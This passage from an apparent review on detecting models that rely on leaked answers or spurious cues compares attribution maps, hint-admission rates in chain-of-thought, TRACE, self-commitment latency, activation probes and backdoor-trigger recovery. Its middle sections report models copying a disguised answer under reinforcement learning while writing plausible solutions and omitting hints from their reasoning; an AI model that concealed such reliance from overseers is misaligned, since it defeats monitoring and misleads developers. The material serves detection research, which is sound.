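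Looking only at the difficult part of a recording may not help either. In the traffic light recording, the expert starts driving at frame 61. The table compares a student that repeats the expert's previous action with one that responds to the light three frames late.

| Student | Correct in frames 61–70 of the recording | Green frames driven on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the previous action | 9 of 10 | 0 of 40 |
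| Responds three frames late | 7 of 10 | 37 of 40 |

The copying student does better even on the ten frames around the change, because from frame 62 on its input shows that the expert has started to drive. It won't have this cue on the road, where it must start the car itself.

Held-out data can reveal the problem if some of the cases lack the trace, like the patients without a chest drain. But developers would have to suspect the drain already to score those patients separately. In a driving recording, no cases lack the trace, because the expert chose the previous action in every frame.

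Measuring the student's deployed score doesn't require such a suspicion. In deployment the student acts or answers on its own, so any trace that the teacher supplied in training is now either missing or produced by the student. A large gap between the offline and deployed scores shows that something is wrong, but copying is only one possible cause. A car that stays put at a green light might be repeating its last action, or it might never have learned to recognize the light. Small errors could also have taken it into a situation that the recordings don't cover.

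To narrow this down, developers can train a second student with noise in place of the suspected trace, as de Haan and colleagues did on MountainCar, and compare the deployed scores. This takes at least one more training run, and possibly several, because Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving students that differed only in random seed could fail in different ways. The action predictability ratio takes less work because it needs only the student's runs, but Torne and colleagues found low ratios in diffusion policies that also got worse with a longer history, so it isn't a universal sign.

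### Attribution maps

An attribution map shades each part of an input by its estimated influence on the model's output. If a model relied on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, the map should highlight the tag, and a developer might notice the problem without having suspected it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis, or identify dog breeds. They planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They then used an intervention test to check whether a model relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to another class, and counted how many switched to the class with the planted cue. A model counted as faulty if more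 than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. The student with notes in the margin, at 77%, would have been in neither group.

They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The table gives the results for images that contain the tag.

| Method | Bone age, faulty model | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, faulty model | Dog breeds, normal model |
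|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but nearly as strongly when the model ignores it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient method highlighted the tag more strongly for the normal model than for the one that relied on it. A developer would therefore learn little from seeing a bright tag on one of these maps. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

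A developer who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. On such bone-age images, the maps from faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. But a similarity below 0.4 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so most of the maps did differ. In practice, a developer with one faulty model has no normal model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanation methods by comparing explanations from the two kinds of model, and argues that some methods may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

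The group also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible cues, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. After a warning, only people who used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept that the user names affects the output, so the user has to think of the tag first. The warning also made people who used TCAV more hesitant about the normal model, whose median fell from 4 to 3.

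Attribution methods for text also disagree with one another. Bastings and colleagues show a movie review in which four common methods rated the importance of the word "eastwood" anywhere from highest to lowest. In their tests with planted words, some of the most popular settings did poorly even when a single word determined the label, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for the language model BERT.

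### Admitting a hint

A model's written reasoning might mention a hint that the model used. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask a question with and without a hint toward a wrong answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

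*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions, which produced 10,276 switched answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged it least often (35.5%) when the hint said that the model had picked the answer in an earlier conversation, and most often (79.4%) when it said that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key.

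These rates depend heavily on the judging procedure. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints attributed to a professor, the two procedures gave 53.9% and 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young thinks more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may all have contributed to the difference.

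The result also depends on whether the tester reads the reasoning or the final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found mentions in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers.

Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, whereas leaked answers in training data are usually right. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) has a better design for studying leaks because it tests no hint, a correct hint and an incorrect hint separately. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, models would be least likely to acknowledge hints that point to the right answer, as most leaked answers do.

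*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But for a developer who wants to find a leak, a model that doesn't mention the hint is a missed case even if its reasoning is faithful. A bigger problem is that Young judged only the answers that had switched, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. If a model mentions a hint and then rejects it, a keyword search alone would count that as an admission.

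### Cutting the reasoning short

A student that gets its answer from a trace shouldn't need most of its reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues turned this idea into a test called TRACE. They cut a reasoning text at several points, force the model to answer at each one, and record how often the forced answers earn the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 r(t)\, dt$$

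where $r(t)$ is the average reward after a fraction $t$ of the text. Suppose a copying model answers correctly 90% of the time at every cut. Its score is 0.90. A model that is right 10% of the time until it has written 80% of its reasoning, and 90% of the time after that, scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

They trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy it while still writing plausible solutions. To label the copied answers, they replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. They flagged a response as suspicious if its TRACE score was above the model's average before training.

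With a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.6 would mean that four in ten flagged programs were wrongly flagged.

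TRACE can also help find a trace that nobody suspected. When about a quarter of the training problems contained the leak, the group sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The model correctly identified the problem number. Clusters based on the text reader's judgements didn't reveal it.

Wang and colleagues list several weaknesses. If the model already copied hints before training, the threshold is too high. A model that keeps writing after it has solved an easy problem gets a high score without copying anything. Multiple-choice questions also work poorly, because a model can guess from the options without much reasoning.

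TRACE needs a way to score the forced answers. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares them with the model's own final answer, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct one. The group gave a small Qwen model 50 grade-school problems, each with and without a line that stated the answer. The model settled on its final answer after a median of 3.2% of the text with the hint and 72.7% without it. This measure separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.878, which is the chance that a random hinted text looks more suspicious than a random unhinted one. The best cut-off classified 89% of the texts correctly, but the group chose it on the same 100 texts. Easy problems caused errors because the model settled early even without a hint.

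In both studies, the hint stayed in the prompt when the tester forced an early answer, so the model could read the answer from the hint even if it would otherwise have worked the problem out. The test therefore shows that the answer was available early, but not that the model relied on it. Neither study tested a student trained on answer-conditioned text. Such a student has no hint in its prompt, so an early forced answer would be a guess.

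### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with hints toward each option in turn. An answer counted as motivated by the hint if the model switched to the hinted option, and as merely aligned with it if the model had already chosen that option without the hint. The probes used only cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

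In two of the models, a probe at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time, even when the model hadn't chosen that option. So finding the trace inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. In one example, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and returned to 95% by the end.

Predicting whether the model would use the hint was harder. Before the model had written anything, probes separated motivated answers from all others with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. When only motivated and aligned answers were compared, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the full reasoning, and probes at the end of the reasoning did better. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained the probes on thousands of questions with the same kinds of hint, and they caution that the results may not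 carry over to subtler influences or other tasks.

### One standard for all the methods

The table compares the methods by whether they found a planted trace, how often they raised false alarms, and whether the tester had to know where to look.

| Method | Planted trace found | False alarms | Tester must know the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention with a planted value | Yes, almost always | Very few in controls | Yes |
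| Held-out score | No | – | No |
| Deployed score | Shows a failure, not its cause | Any other fault lowers it too | No |
| Attribution maps | Visible cues, if known | Frequent | Mostly |
| Admission of hints | 40% to 90% of switched answers, by model | Not measured | Yes |
| TRACE | F1 near 1.0 in mathematics, 0.6 in code | Not given separately | No, but needs a clean starting model |
| Self-commitment | AUROC 0.878 | Not given separately | No, but needs a baseline |
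| Probes before the reasoning | AUROC 0.65 to 0.82 | Depend on the cut-off | Yes, with labelled examples |

This comparison favors intervention tests, because most of these studies used one to decide which models or answers had relied on the trace. Bastings and colleagues provide a more independent check, because they knew which models had trained on the planted words. Their results show that the test works extremely well when the tester knows exactly what to insert. On reviews and comments where only the planted words predicted the label, models trained on those words were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without them scored 50%, which is chance.

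The methods that don't require this knowledge have other requirements. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, describes how to read an unknown trigger phrase from a model's weights, but the method requires a trusted reference model and a set of clean fine-tuned models.

False alarms also matter more when copying is rare. Suppose 5% of a student's answers rely on a trace, and a test catches 89% of them while wrongly flagging 11% of the rest, which is roughly how the self-commitment test would perform if its errors were evenly split. Of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 45 that were copied and 105 that were not, so 70% of the flags would be wrong. A developer can still use the flagged answers to see which part of the input to suspect, then test it directly by setting that part to a wrong value.
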